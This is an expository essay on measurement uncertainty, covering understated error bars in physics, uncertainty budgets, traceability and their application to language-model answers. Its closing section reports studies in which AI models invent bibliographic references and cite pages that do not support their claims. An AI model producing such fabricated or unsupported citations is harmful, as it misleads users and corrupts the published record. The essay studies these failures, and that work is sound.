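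The speed of light is the best-known case of scientists understating their uncertainty. Henrion and Fischhoff plotted measurements from 1875 to 1958, and the blog post *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* points out that the values shifted by far more than their error bars. Between 1935 and 1941, the measurements converged on a value 17 km/s below today's. Some physicists proposed that the speed of light itself was changing.

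Estimates of the distance from the Earth to the Sun have a similar history. Cherry (1995) notes that each investigator's best value lay outside the limits the previous investigator had reported. Of eleven ranges published between 1931 and 1961, only two contain the modern value of 92.956 million miles.

Better equipment does not necessarily make stated uncertainties more reliable. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, followed successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime. The errors shrank over the years, but no faster than the stated uncertainties.

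### 41,000 measurements

The largest study of this kind is by Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, who collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. Every quantity had at least five independent measurements. Bailey paired the measurements of each quantity and divided the difference between the two values by its standard uncertainty:

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

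Comparing two measurements of the same quantity requires no reference value. Let z be the absolute difference between them divided by their combined standard uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, z should exceed 2 in about 5% of pairs and almost never exceed 5.

| Data | z above 2 | z above 5 | Limit that contains 95% of pairs |
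|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% | 2.0 |
| Medicine | 18% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 35% | 12% | 9.0 |

In the interlaboratory data, disagreements of more than five standard uncertainties were about 200,000 times as common as a normal distribution predicts. Relative to their stated uncertainties, medical trials agreed with each other about as well as physics experiments did, although physics measurements often have smaller percentage uncertainties. Some of the medical disagreement reflects differences in what the trials measured. In the most inconsistent medical comparison, of fever after two kinds of whooping cough vaccine, the studies had different kinds of patients and defined minor side effects differently.

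Most physicists judge the usual size of their errors fairly well, but a minority of results are wrong by far more than their stated uncertainties suggest. If errors were normally distributed and every uncertainty were understated by the same factor, that factor would have to be 2.2 for 2.4% of particle physics pairs to have a z above 5. Then 37% of pairs would have a z above 2, but the actual figure is 16%.

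A Student's t distribution fitted the data best. It resembles a normal curve near the middle, but its tails thin out more slowly, at a rate that depends on its degrees of freedom, ν. A normal curve has infinite ν. Bailey's fits gave ν values from 1.6 for interlaboratory comparisons to 3.3 for medicine. When ν is 2, a disagreement of more than 10 standard uncertainties is about a quarter as likely as one of more than 5. Under a normal distribution, it is less than a million-billionth as likely.

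An uncertainty stated as "k = 2, about 95%" can describe a laboratory's ordinary errors well but give almost no information about how large its worst errors will be.

### Why the stated uncertainties are too small

An uncertainty budget includes only effects that somebody thought of. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be wrong by three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. At the Large Electron Positron collider in Geneva, current leaking from nearby railway lines disturbed the magnets for years before anyone noticed. Germany's national metrology institute reported a value for Newton's gravitational constant that was 50 standard uncertainties from the accepted one, and finding the cause, a wrong assumption about one component, took eight years.

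Repeating a measurement in the same laboratory rarely exposes systematic errors. Youden (1961) observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that physicists often based a stated error on a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how consistent the laboratory's own results are.

Researchers do vary the conditions to look for hidden effects, and Bailey's explanation for the heavy tails starts from there. An unknown effect attracts attention only if it changes the results by more than their expected scatter. Large effects usually do, but with only a few independent checks some slip through by luck. In Bailey's model, the published errors follow a t distribution with

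ν ≈ N − 1 + α

where N is the number of independent measurements used as checks and α describes how quickly large effects become rarer. Three such measurements and an α of 1 give a ν of 3, close to the values for medicine and particle physics. The model is plausible, but Bailey had to assume the form of the distribution of hidden effects, partly by analogy with failures in power grids and spacecraft. The evidence against other explanations is stronger. Leaving out measurements from before 2000 did not thin the tails in most fields, and selective publication of normally distributed results would have to suppress millions of studies to produce one false result at five standard uncertainties.

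Physicists also know roughly what value to expect, so they have more reason to search for mistakes when a result looks odd than when it matches the accepted value. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agreed better than those published many years apart, which suggests that expectations or shared methods make them more alike. Medical results showed no such pattern.

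Close agreement between measurements can be misleading. Henrion and Fischhoff give the example of a number that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. Six measurements made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

### Safe or precise

If stated uncertainties are too small, laboratories could state larger ones. *Assessing accuracy in measurement* (Grégis, 2019) examines whether stated uncertainties should favour safety over precision. This question arises whenever physicists combine the best current measurements into a consistent set of constants, which they have done since 1929 without agreeing on an answer.

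The argument for a safety margin is that others build on the result. An engineer or regulator who relies on an interval that is too narrow may do real damage, and usually cannot check the interval. Shlyakhter proposes multiplying stated uncertainties by a default safety factor based on past errors in the same field. Judging by Bailey's figures, the factor would be about 1.9 in particle physics, where 95% of pairs of measurements agree within 3.7 standard uncertainties instead of 2.0. Interlaboratory comparisons would need a factor of about 4.6, and some very large disagreements would remain even then.

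The case for precision is that wide intervals hide mistakes. When physicists were preparing to redefine the kilogram, a new method based on counting silicon atoms disagreed with an established type of balance, and the conflict led to improvements in both. If the uncertainties had been several times larger, the two methods would have appeared to agree, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate. Overstated uncertainties also accumulate when one laboratory's result becomes another's input, and they cost money, as with the biscuit manufacturer who puts extra biscuits in every packet. The GUM recommends stating a realistic uncertainty instead of a "safe" one.

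Grégis suggests thinking of accuracy as something science achieves gradually by correcting errors. This view favours precise statements in research, where other groups will test them, but it is little help to someone who has to act before the errors are corrected. Both needs can be met if a laboratory reports its own best estimate of the uncertainty and someone separately publishes how often such estimates have proved right. Readers who need a margin of safety can then add one.

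### Blind comparison

Metrology's main remedy is to have several laboratories measure the same thing. An organiser sends a mass standard from one laboratory to the next, or divides a sample of sediment among them. Each laboratory reports a value and an uncertainty without knowing the others' results or the expected value.

Suppose one laboratory reports 10.0 ± 0.2 and another 10.6 ± 0.3, both with k = 2. The standard uncertainties are 0.10 and 0.15. If the errors are independent, the expanded uncertainty of the difference is

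U = 2 × √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.36

The results differ by 0.6, well over 0.36, so at least one laboratory has probably understated its uncertainty or made a mistake. The z is 3.3, and under a normal distribution a value at least that large would occur by chance about once in 1,100 comparisons. In Bailey's interlaboratory data, 23% of pairs had a z above 3.

Checking whether the two intervals overlap is a weaker test. Results of 10.0 and 10.4 with the same uncertainties would overlap, although their difference of 0.4 is still more than 0.36. If both laboratories used the same faulty reference, the shared error would cancel in the difference, so their results could agree perfectly even though both were wrong.

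When laboratories measure the same quantity, their results often differ by more than their stated uncertainties explain. The chemists Thompson and Ellison call this excess scatter "dark uncertainty". Bailey reports that in six of the 28 comparisons Thompson and Ellison studied, the results were spread more than five times as widely as the stated uncertainties implied. A comparison alone doesn't show which laboratory is wrong. Finding out takes a trusted reference value, more laboratories or an investigation of the methods.

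Some evidence suggests that regular comparison helps. Bailey looked separately at six leading national institutes, including NIST and NPL, which share methods and often compare results. For physical standards such as mass and length, their ν was about 10, so extreme disagreements were far rarer than elsewhere. But for chemical measurements, such as the amount of mercury in salmon, the same institutes had a ν of about 2, so their experience did not carry over to harder tasks. Even the ν of 10 may overstate how reliable their stated uncertainties are, because laboratories that use the same methods can share errors that are found only when somebody invents a different method.

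### Inquiry without a number

This record may cast doubt on whether the number is worth reporting, but Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, argue that looking for sources of uncertainty is an essential part of measurement whether or not it produces a number. Their examples are three early measurements of the speed of light.

In 1728 James Bradley worked out the speed of light from small yearly shifts in the apparent positions of stars. He estimated an uncertainty of two arcseconds for those positions but did not carry it through to the speed. In 1849 Hippolyte Fizeau sent a beam of light between the teeth of a spinning wheel to a distant mirror and back. He averaged 28 results and gave no uncertainty, but he varied the opening, the distance and the speed of the wheel and found that the results stayed consistent. Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment 27 years later and reported 300,400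 ± 300 km/s. His report ran to 300 pages, 75 of them on errors in the method.

Beauchemin and Staley see much the same work in all three cases. Each physicist asked what could have changed the result, tested some of the possibilities and reported enough for others to judge whether the value suited their purposes. Cornu's ±300 km/s was the 0.1% precision that Cornu had aimed for from the start, rather than a combined total of the errors. Cornu argued in the report that each source of error was small enough to be consistent with that precision.

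The speed of light is now defined as 299,792.458 km/s, so Cornu's value was off by about 608 km/s, twice the stated uncertainty. Limiting each effect to just under 0.1% did not guarantee a total that small, because ten independent effects of that size would combine to about 0.3%. Because Cornu gave a number for the uncertainty, readers can see that it was too small, which they can't do with Fizeau's report because it gives no such number.

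Beauchemin and Staley accept that numbers allow finer distinctions. They doubt that anyone would have considered fixing the value of the speed of light in 1983 without a long series of measurements with ever smaller uncertainties, which had reached ±1.1 m/s by 1972. Their argument therefore supports reporting the checks made on a result as well as its numerical uncertainty. A report on a model's answer might state that the answer stayed the same when the question was reworded and that it matches a named handbook. Reporting these checks would be useful even where nobody can justify a percentage.

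### Holding models to the standard of instruments

A model whose 95% intervals contained the true value exactly 95% of the time would do better than most of the sciences in Bailey's study. Models are not close to that. In the FermiEval test, about 35% of the small models' 99% intervals missed the reference answer. Hammitt and Shlyakhter report that when people, including experts, estimate quantities from judgement, 20% to 45% of the true values typically fall outside their 98% intervals. The tasks differ, but the models' miss rate is closer to that of unaided human judgement than to the 7% for particle properties. Laboratory methods seem to have made stated uncertainties more accurate, but not fully accurate.

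Where answers are easy to check, weather forecasters are a fairer standard for models than physicists are, and a higher one. The physicists who measured the speed of light in the 1930s had to wait years for a better value, whereas a developer can test a model on thousands of questions with known answers in a day. Weather forecasters also make many similar forecasts and get quick feedback, and Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite them as the classic example of experts whose probabilities match the outcomes.

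When answers are hard to check, a developer can compare several models, as physicists compare laboratories, but the comparison is less useful. Models trained on much the same text can share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, as it was when physicists converged on a speed of light 17 km/s too low. Disagreement is more informative. If two models give intervals as far apart as 10.0 ± 0.2 and 10.6 ± 0.3, a user knows that at least one needs checking, even without knowing the right answer.

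## Uncertainty budgets

An uncertainty budget is a metrologist's list of everything that might have made a measurement wrong, and the figure after the ± sign is calculated from it. When two laboratories' results conflict, staff can go through the list to look for the cause. A similar list for a language model's answer would show a user why the answer might be wrong, which a bare "80%" doesn't. Researchers have named most of the entries such a list would need, but they have not found a way to quantify each one.

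### The thermometer's budget

The laboratory's result for the water bath, 20.20 °C ± 0.09 °C, takes account of three sources of uncertainty.

The calibration certificate lists an expanded uncertainty of 0.06 °C (k = 2) for the +0.2 °C correction. Dividing by k gives a standard uncertainty of 0.03 °C, which is due to the reference standard and the comparison with it.

The display shows only tenths of a degree, so "20.0" can stand for anything between 19.95 °C and 20.05 °C, and the laboratory has no reason to think any value in this range more likely than another. A flat distribution with half-width a has a standard deviation of a/√3, so this entry is 0.05/√3 = 0.029 °C.

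Currents in the bath make repeated readings vary slightly. The display is too coarse to show this, so the laboratory takes 20 readings with a more sensitive probe and finds a standard deviation of 0.02 °C. The probe doesn't have to be accurate, because only the changes between readings matter.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Square | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | 0.030 °C | 0.00090 | 42% |
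| Display resolution | 0.029 °C | 0.00083 | 39% |
| Repeatability | 0.020 °C | 0.00040 | 19% |
| Combined | 0.046 °C | 0.00213 | 100% |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the laboratory adds the squares and takes the square root of the total. Adding the three uncertainties directly would give 0.079 °C, which would be right only if the errors always rose and fell together. Multiplying 0.046 °C by a coverage factor of 2 gives 0.092 °C, which rounds to 0.09 °C. (The 0.045 °C used earlier is half of the rounded figure.)

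The last column shows which entries are most worth reducing. Halving the repeatability entry would lower the combined uncertainty only from 0.046 °C to 0.043 °C, whereas a display that showed hundredths would lower it to 0.036 °C.

### The propagation formula

This sum of squares is a special case of a general formula that JCGM gives in the GUM. The laboratory first writes the measurand as a function of everything that feeds into it, Y = f(X₁, …, X_N). The combined standard uncertainty, u_c, then follows from

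u_c²(y) = Σ cᵢ² u²(xᵢ) + 2 Σ cᵢ cⱼ u(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every pair of different inputs.

The sensitivity coefficient, cᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ, is how much the result changes when input i changes by one unit. For the bath, f is the sum of the reading, the correction, and two terms for rounding and currents whose best estimates are zero, so every coefficient is 1. In other measurements the coefficients convert units. Ethanol's boiling point rises by about 0.25 °C per kilopascal of air pressure. If a chemist corrects a measured boiling point to standard pressure, and the pressure reading has a standard uncertainty of 0.4 kPa, the entry in the budget is 0.1 °C.

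The covariance, u(xᵢ, xⱼ), is positive when the errors in two inputs tend to have the same sign. Suppose the laboratory puts two thermometers of the same type in the bath and averages their readings. If all their errors were independent, the average would have a standard uncertainty of 0.033 °C. But if both calibration certificates rely on the same reference standard, the thermometers share its error, and the uncertainty is 0.039 °C. Even the average of a hundred such thermometers would have an uncertainty of at least 0.03 °C.

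The formula treats f as roughly a straight line over the range of likely errors. Where that is a poor approximation, laboratories can use a Monte Carlo method, described in a JCGM supplement to the GUM. A computer draws a value for each input from its distribution, calculates the result, repeats this many times and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

### Type A and Type B

The GUM sorts the entries in a budget by how the laboratory evaluated them. A Type A evaluation uses statistics on repeated readings, like the 20 readings from the sensitive probe. If n readings have a standard deviation s, the standard uncertainty is s for a single reading and s/√n for their mean. A Type B evaluation uses any other knowledge, such as a certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar instruments. In the bath's budget, the entries for the reference standard and the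 display are Type B.

Type A and Type B evaluations both produce standard deviations, which enter the formula in the same way. A Type B figure can be at least as reliable as a Type A one. A standard deviation from only five readings is itself uncertain by about a third, and a figure from a good certificate, which is also based on repeated readings taken by someone else, may be less uncertain than that.

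Taking more readings would not reduce the Type B entries here. If the laboratory averaged 100 readings, the repeatability entry would shrink to 0.002 °C, but the combined uncertainty would still be 0.042 °C.

### A draft budget for a model's answer

Suppose a chemist asks a model with web search for the boiling point of a solvent. A draft uncertainty budget for the answer would have at least six entries.

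| Source | What could go wrong | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Question wording | The model gives a different figure for "bp" than for "boiling point" | Ask in several wordings |
| Sampling | The same request yields 78 °C once and 79 °C the next time | Ask repeatedly |
| Ambiguity | "Alcohol" could mean ethanol or isopropyl alcohol | List the possible meanings and judge how likely each is |
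| Missing or outdated knowledge | The model learned a wrong figure, or one that chemists have since corrected | Compare past answers with a handbook |
| Retrieved documents | The search finds a page about a mixture with water | Repeat the search, and check the pages against a handbook |
| Interpretation of the output | A program extracts "1" from "78 °C at 1 atm" | Have several people or programs read the same reply |

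Wording and sampling allow a Type A evaluation, because a developer can vary them as often as they like. Missing knowledge requires a Type B evaluation, because the evidence has to come from outside the model. Retrieval needs both types, because two searches may find different pages or the same wrong page. Bilson and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty for classifiers, including faults in the training data and the choice of model, but a classifier has no prompt that could be reworded or free text that could be misread.

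Metrologists distinguish repeatability, the agreement of results under unchanged conditions, from reproducibility, the agreement when the operator, place or instrument changes. Sampling ten replies to one prompt measures only repeatability. Rewording the prompt and running a fresh search for each reply comes closer to measuring reproducibility, although the model stays the same.

### What repetition misses

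The scatter among a model's answers to a repeated question is easy to measure, but it is only part of the model's uncertainty. For example, two models might each answer 80% of a large set of questions correctly. Model A has an 80% chance of being right on every question, each time someone asks it. Model B is always right on the same 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest.

If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both models. This total has two parts. With pᵢ as the chance of a right answer to question i, and p̄ as the average of these chances,

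p̄(1 − p̄) = mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

Repeating a question reveals the variance within questions, which is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), but not the variance between questions, which is the variance of pᵢ.

| Model | Within questions | Between questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

A user who asks model A the same question 11 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Model B gives the same answer all 11 times, and that answer is wrong on a fifth of the questions. Estimating model B's uncertainty from the scatter of its answers would therefore give zero. A laboratory would make the same mistake if it assigned a thermometer zero uncertainty because its display showed 20.0 °C every time.

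Real models fall between A and B. A tester with reference answers can locate a model between them by asking every question twice. Both answers are right for 64% of the questions with model A and for 80% with model B. The variance between questions is the share of questions with both answers right, minus the square of the accuracy. If another model with 80% accuracy got both answers right for 76% of the questions, its variance would be 0.12 between questions and 0.04 within them. NIST's statistical models for benchmark scores divide the variance in a similar way.

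### Attempts to separate the sources

Work published in 2026 has gone further in taking model uncertainty apart. Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, describe a request to a model as a tree with random branches. A person who wants to know Scotland's capital may type a full question or just "capital scotland". The model may reply "It is Edinburgh" or, by an unlucky draw, "Glasgow". A person or another model then reads the reply and forms a judgement. For a prompt x, a reply y and an interpretation z, the probability of the whole path is

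p(x, y, z) = p(x) · p(y | x) · p(z | x, y)

An analyst decides which branches to hold fixed, which to vary, and which replies count as the same answer. Herbold and Lemmerich want every analysis to state these choices, much as a laboratory states the conditions of its measurements. To compute semantic entropy, for example, an analyst usually fixes the prompt, varies the reply and groups replies by meaning.

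The tree also includes the uncertainty that arises when someone interprets a reply. Hardly anyone has calculated this, so nobody knows whether readers usually reduce a model's uncertainty, pass it on or add to it. This matters most when one AI system acts on another's output. The framework includes no measurements, and its basic form treats the trained model as fixed. A model that replies "Glasgow" every time would therefore have no uncertainty in its branch of the tree. Herbold and Lemmerich suggest treating the model as random, but leave this as an extension.

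*Why Don't You Know?* tested how different kinds of doubt affect uncertainty scores. The researchers built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, such as which football club was first to win three named European cups. Another has several acceptable answers, for example when it asks for one of the factions in the English Civil War. The third omits essential information, for example by asking about "those tournaments" without naming them.

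To rate each method, the researchers discarded the answers it marked as most uncertain and measured how much the quality of the rest improved. A rating of 1 means the improvement matched that of a perfect ranking, and 0 means it matched that of discarding answers at random. The table gives averages over five models. Semantic density, one of the methods, measures how close sampled answers are in meaning to the model's main answer.

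| Method | Single right answer | Several right answers | Single right answer plus ambiguous questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Semantic density | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

A model can look less certain than it should when a question has several right answers. If there are N equally good answers and the model knows them all, it gives each a probability of 1/N, and a score based on −log p is log N. If the question asks for a desert animal and the model knows ten, the score is 2.3, the same as for a model that knows nothing and guesses among ten candidates.

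Ambiguity makes a model look too certain, as with the model that always took "alcohol" to mean ethanol. GPT-4.1 did not ask for clarification on any of the 539 ambiguous questions, and the highest rate among the five models was 3.5%. The prompt's instruction to provide only the answer probably contributed. None of the five was a reasoning model, so current systems may behave differently.

These results make it difficult to use such an uncertainty score as the total of a budget. In the thermometer's budget, every independent source of uncertainty increases the total, but an ambiguous question can lower the score even though it makes a wrong answer more likely.

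The sources are also hard to keep apart. *The Origins of Stochasticity* describes a reply as

y = f(P(x, θ))

where the question x and the model's trained parameters θ determine the token probabilities P, and the decoding procedure f turns these into text. The researchers assign one source of uncertainty to each of the four elements. This looks like the GUM's measurement equation, but the four elements act in sequence. An unclear question can flatten the token probabilities, and flatter probabilities give the random draw more influence. A budget that listed all four side by side would count some of the same doubt more than once. The researchers acknowledge that the contributions of the data and the model are difficult to disentangle. They treat the doubt that builds up during long reasoning as a consequence of the four sources, not as a fifth.

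Their experiments compare uncertainty methods and don't estimate the size of each source, but they show how much the setup affects what scatter among answers indicates. When the small model Qwen3-1.7B had to solve school mathematics problems without writing out its reasoning, it was rarely right, and agreement among its answers was slightly worse than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.46). When it wrote out its reasoning, the AUROC was 0.88. A developer who estimated the budget's sampling entry in one setting could not have reused it in the other.

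Larger models in the study gave more accurate answers and had lower uncertainty estimates, which the researchers take as a sign of better calibration. However, the study tested only two sizes from each of two model families, and lower estimates alone don't show better calibration. If the scatter among repeated answers shrinks faster than the errors as models improve, repeating a question will reveal less and less of the possible error.

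### The missing equation

The six-entry table for the chemist's question is only a checklist. Turning it into a budget would require a function f that links the sources to the result. Without f, there are no sensitivity coefficients, so no one can apply the propagation formula.

This function doesn't have to be simple. In a 2020 guide to measurement models, JCGM accepts functions that are wholly or partly empirical, and ones that only a sophisticated numerical algorithm can evaluate. A language model is a numerical algorithm, so anyone with a copy of it can calculate exactly how a question leads to token probabilities. But this calculation has no variable for ethanol's actual boiling point or for what the model failed to learn, so nobody can work out how sensitive the error is to missing knowledge.

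The Monte Carlo method is a partial solution. A developer can draw a wording, a set of documents and a reply at random, and repeat this a thousand times. To include uncertainty from missing knowledge, they would also have to draw the model at random from all those its training could plausibly have produced. Researchers approximate this by training several copies of a model, or several small add-ons to the same one. *The Origins of Stochasticity* ranks both among the most computationally demanding methods, and both require access to the model's parameters. Copies that learned from the same texts are also likely to share mistakes, as are thermometers calibrated against the same standard.

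Another obstacle is that the sources of uncertainty interact. Suppose 20% of a model's answers in a test are wrong. The developer rewrites the vague questions, which lowers the error rate to 14%, and then supplies the right documents, which lowers it to 5%. If the developer had supplied the documents first, the rate would have dropped to 9%, and then to 5% after the questions were rewritten. Vague questions account for 6 percentage points in one order and 4 in the other, so their entry in the budget has no fixed size. The budget is still useful, because supplying the documents reduces errors more in either order.

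### Working without the equation

Laboratories that use machine learning in their measurements face a smaller version of this problem, and they can treat the program's error as one more entry. Suppose a program estimates the temperature at the centre of the bath from the thermometer at its edge. Nobody has an equation for the program's errors, but the laboratory can compare its estimates with direct measurements in 50 baths. If the differences average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.06 °C, the combined uncertainty becomes

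√(0.046² + 0.06²) = 0.076 °C

and the expanded uncertainty rises from 0.09 °C to 0.15 °C. This may be slightly too large, because the differences already include some of the thermometer's own error.

A developer could do the same for the boiling points a language model gives. They would ask the model for the boiling point of each of many solvents ten times, then compare each solvent's average answer with the handbook value. If the averages have a root-mean-square error of 2.0 °C and single answers scatter around their averages with a standard deviation of 0.7 °C, a single answer has a standard uncertainty of √(2.0² + 0.7²) = 2.1 °C. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from errors shared by the ten answers for each solvent.

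This approach produces a budget, but one that explains little about where the error comes from. The 2.0 °C entry combines the effects of wrong facts, misunderstood questions and anything else that affects all ten answers alike. It applies only to solvents like those in the test. The calculation works only for numerical answers, not for names, such as diagnoses.

The alternative to an uncertainty budget is to measure the total error directly. A developer grades a large batch of single answers, collected under conditions of actual use, and reports how often or how far they were wrong. Corrected confidence figures and conformal intervals work this way. In metrology, laboratories can similarly estimate uncertainty from the spread of results when several of them test the same material.

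Measuring the total requires no list of sources, so it includes even those nobody has thought of, provided they affected the test. This is a considerable advantage, given how often physicists have overlooked an important effect. But the total doesn't show what to fix. A developer who changes the search tool also has to repeat the whole test, whereas a laboratory that buys a better display can replace one entry in its budget. Nor does the total show the user why an answer is uncertain. An answer marked 80% may need a clearer question or a check in a handbook, and the figure doesn't show which.

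A developer who both estimates the individual sources of error and measures the total error on a test can use one to check the other. If the estimated sources predict much less error than the test measures, the list is missing something. For the model with a variance of 0.12 between questions and 0.04 within them, three quarters of the total comes from something that repeating the questions did not reveal. For now, the measured total is the better basis for the uncertainty reported with an answer, and the list of sources is more useful for deciding what to do about the error.

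### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Machine-learning researchers often divide uncertainty into two kinds instead of listing its sources. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data can in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty, which more data will not remove, comes from chance in the process itself, as in the roll of a die. Prabhudesai, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) applied this division to language models and added a third kind, prompt ambiguity.

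Later work has moved further from the division. *The Origins of Stochasticity* describes it as a useful foundation but too crude for language models. Herbold and Lemmerich drop it because the boundary is often unclear and the calculations are the same on both sides. Ambiguity, for example, is hard to place on either side, because more training data won't reveal which alcohol a user means, but the user can clarify it in one word.

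Whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what the person trying to reduce it can change. Sampling is pure chance, but a developer can switch it off with a setting. Missing knowledge is the standard example of reducible uncertainty, but a user can't retrain the model and has to look elsewhere for the answer.

Metrologists had a similar problem with the words "random" and "systematic", because the same error can be random at one stage and systematic at the next. Scatter in a calibration laboratory's readings is random, but it leaves a fixed error in the certificate that affects every later reading in the same way. To avoid this problem, the GUM classifies each entry in the budget by how the laboratory evaluated it, and treats the resulting standard deviations alike.

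It would be more useful to know what to do about the uncertainty in a model's answer. *Why Don't You Know?* matches each source of uncertainty to an action. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to give one. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user what they mean. If several answers are right, it can give any of them. A report could then read "78 °C, 60%; the main doubt is which alcohol you mean". None of the 16 methods in the study could identify the main doubt, because each reduces all the doubt about an answer to a single score.

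## Traceability to a reference

The largest entry in the thermometer's uncertainty budget, 0.030 °C, comes from a calibration certificate. For that figure, the laboratory with the water bath relies on a calibration laboratory, which relied on a national institute. Metrologists call a result traceable if a documented chain of calibrations links it to an agreed reference. For a language model's answer, the reference might be the source the model cites, an answer key or, in mathematics, a program that checks proofs.

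### The thermometer's chain

In the VIM's definition, which *Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025) reproduces, every calibration in the chain contributes to the uncertainty of the final result. The chain for the water bath starts at a national metrology institute. Staff there use fixed points such as the triple point of water, at which ice, water and vapour coexist and to which the international temperature scale assigns 0.01 °C. The institute calibrates a reference thermometer for a calibration laboratory. That laboratory uses it only to calibrate a working thermometer, and compares customers' thermometers with the working one. Plausible standard uncertainties would be:

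| Step | Added at this step | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points at the national institute | 0.001 °C | 0.001 °C |
| Calibration laboratory's reference thermometer | 0.004 °C | 0.004 °C |
| Calibration laboratory's working thermometer | 0.012 °C | 0.013 °C |
| Thermometer for the water bath | 0.027 °C | 0.030 °C |
| Reading in the bath (display and currents) | 0.035 °C | 0.046 °C |

The contributions combine as in the uncertainty budget, so the total never decreases from one step to the next, however careful the later steps are. In this example, most of the increase comes near the end of the chain. If the national institute calibrated the bath thermometer directly, and that comparison still added 0.027 °C, the final uncertainty would drop only to 0.044 °C.

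Errors travel down the chain too. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* demonstrates this with a balance that reads too high by a fixed amount. Suppose a mass standard labelled 100.000 g really has a mass of 100.002 g, and the balance shows 100.010 g. The laboratory concludes that the balance reads 0.010 g too high, although the true figure is 0.008 g. When another object shows 50.010 g, the laboratory reports 50.000 g, but its mass is 50.002 g. Leaving out random errors, the relation is

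M = x − (x_cal − m_std) − E_std

where M is the object's mass, x its reading, x_cal the reading for the standard, m_std the labelled mass of the standard and E_std the error in that label. The standard's error of 0.002 g reappears in full in the result.

### Why a record of origin is not enough

Traceability is a property of a result, not of an instrument or an organisation. A thermometer's reading is traceable only within the temperature range its calibration certificate covers. For the same reason, passing an audit does not make all of a model's answers traceable.

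White, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance information in metrological traceability*, distinguish traceability from provenance, the history of a piece of data. Software around a model could record the model's version, the prompt, the searches and the pages they returned, which would help someone investigate a wrong answer. But even a complete record of how a model arrived at 79 °C for ethanol's boiling point doesn't show how far that answer is from the true value. Estimating the error requires comparing the answer with a more accurately known value.

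The comparison must also be kept up to date. White and colleagues quote an older NIST definition under which traceability exists only while a laboratory continues to collect evidence. In their example, a national institute measures an object using both its primary standard and a separate control standard, then repeats the measurements much later. If the two standards start to disagree, the institute knows that something has drifted.

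A traceability chain can include software. Bilson and colleagues count processing steps as links, so a classifier's output can feed into a later measurement if its uncertainty is reported with it. An AI agent that passes "78 °C" to another program without an uncertainty breaks the chain.

### Citations

If a model cites a handbook for ethanol's boiling point, the citation can link the answer to a reference only if the handbook exists, contains the stated value and is correct about it.

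A model without web search has to produce references from what it learned in training. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it. They searched four bibliographic indexes for the titles in 24,518 responses. The title matched no paper in 55.4% of all responses, and in 35.3% of those from the five models released in 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest share, 10.2%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21.3% of the references it gave were fabricated. Even when the paper and its identifier were real, the author list was right in only about half of cases. Models typically named the first author correctly and invented the others.

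Some invented references reach print. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They counted only the increase since chatbots appeared, because some titles were impossible to match even before then. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. When journals published preprints containing such references, 85.3% of the references remained in the published version.

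Models that can search the web mostly cite pages that exist, but those pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 such models. For the 11 from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. More searching made this worse. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

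These figures may be too pessimistic. A model did the grading and marked a claim as unsupported whenever it was uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted for every uncited sentence before it, whether or not it was intended to support them. The sample may also be smaller than the study describes. The published success rates are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered about 30 questions rather than 130.

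*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, found that 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations. In one case, a model wrote that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024. It linked to the authority's page about the case, which gives the closing date as 3 November. In EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study by European public broadcasters, journalists rated more than 3,000 AI answers about the news and also found serious sourcing problems in about a third.

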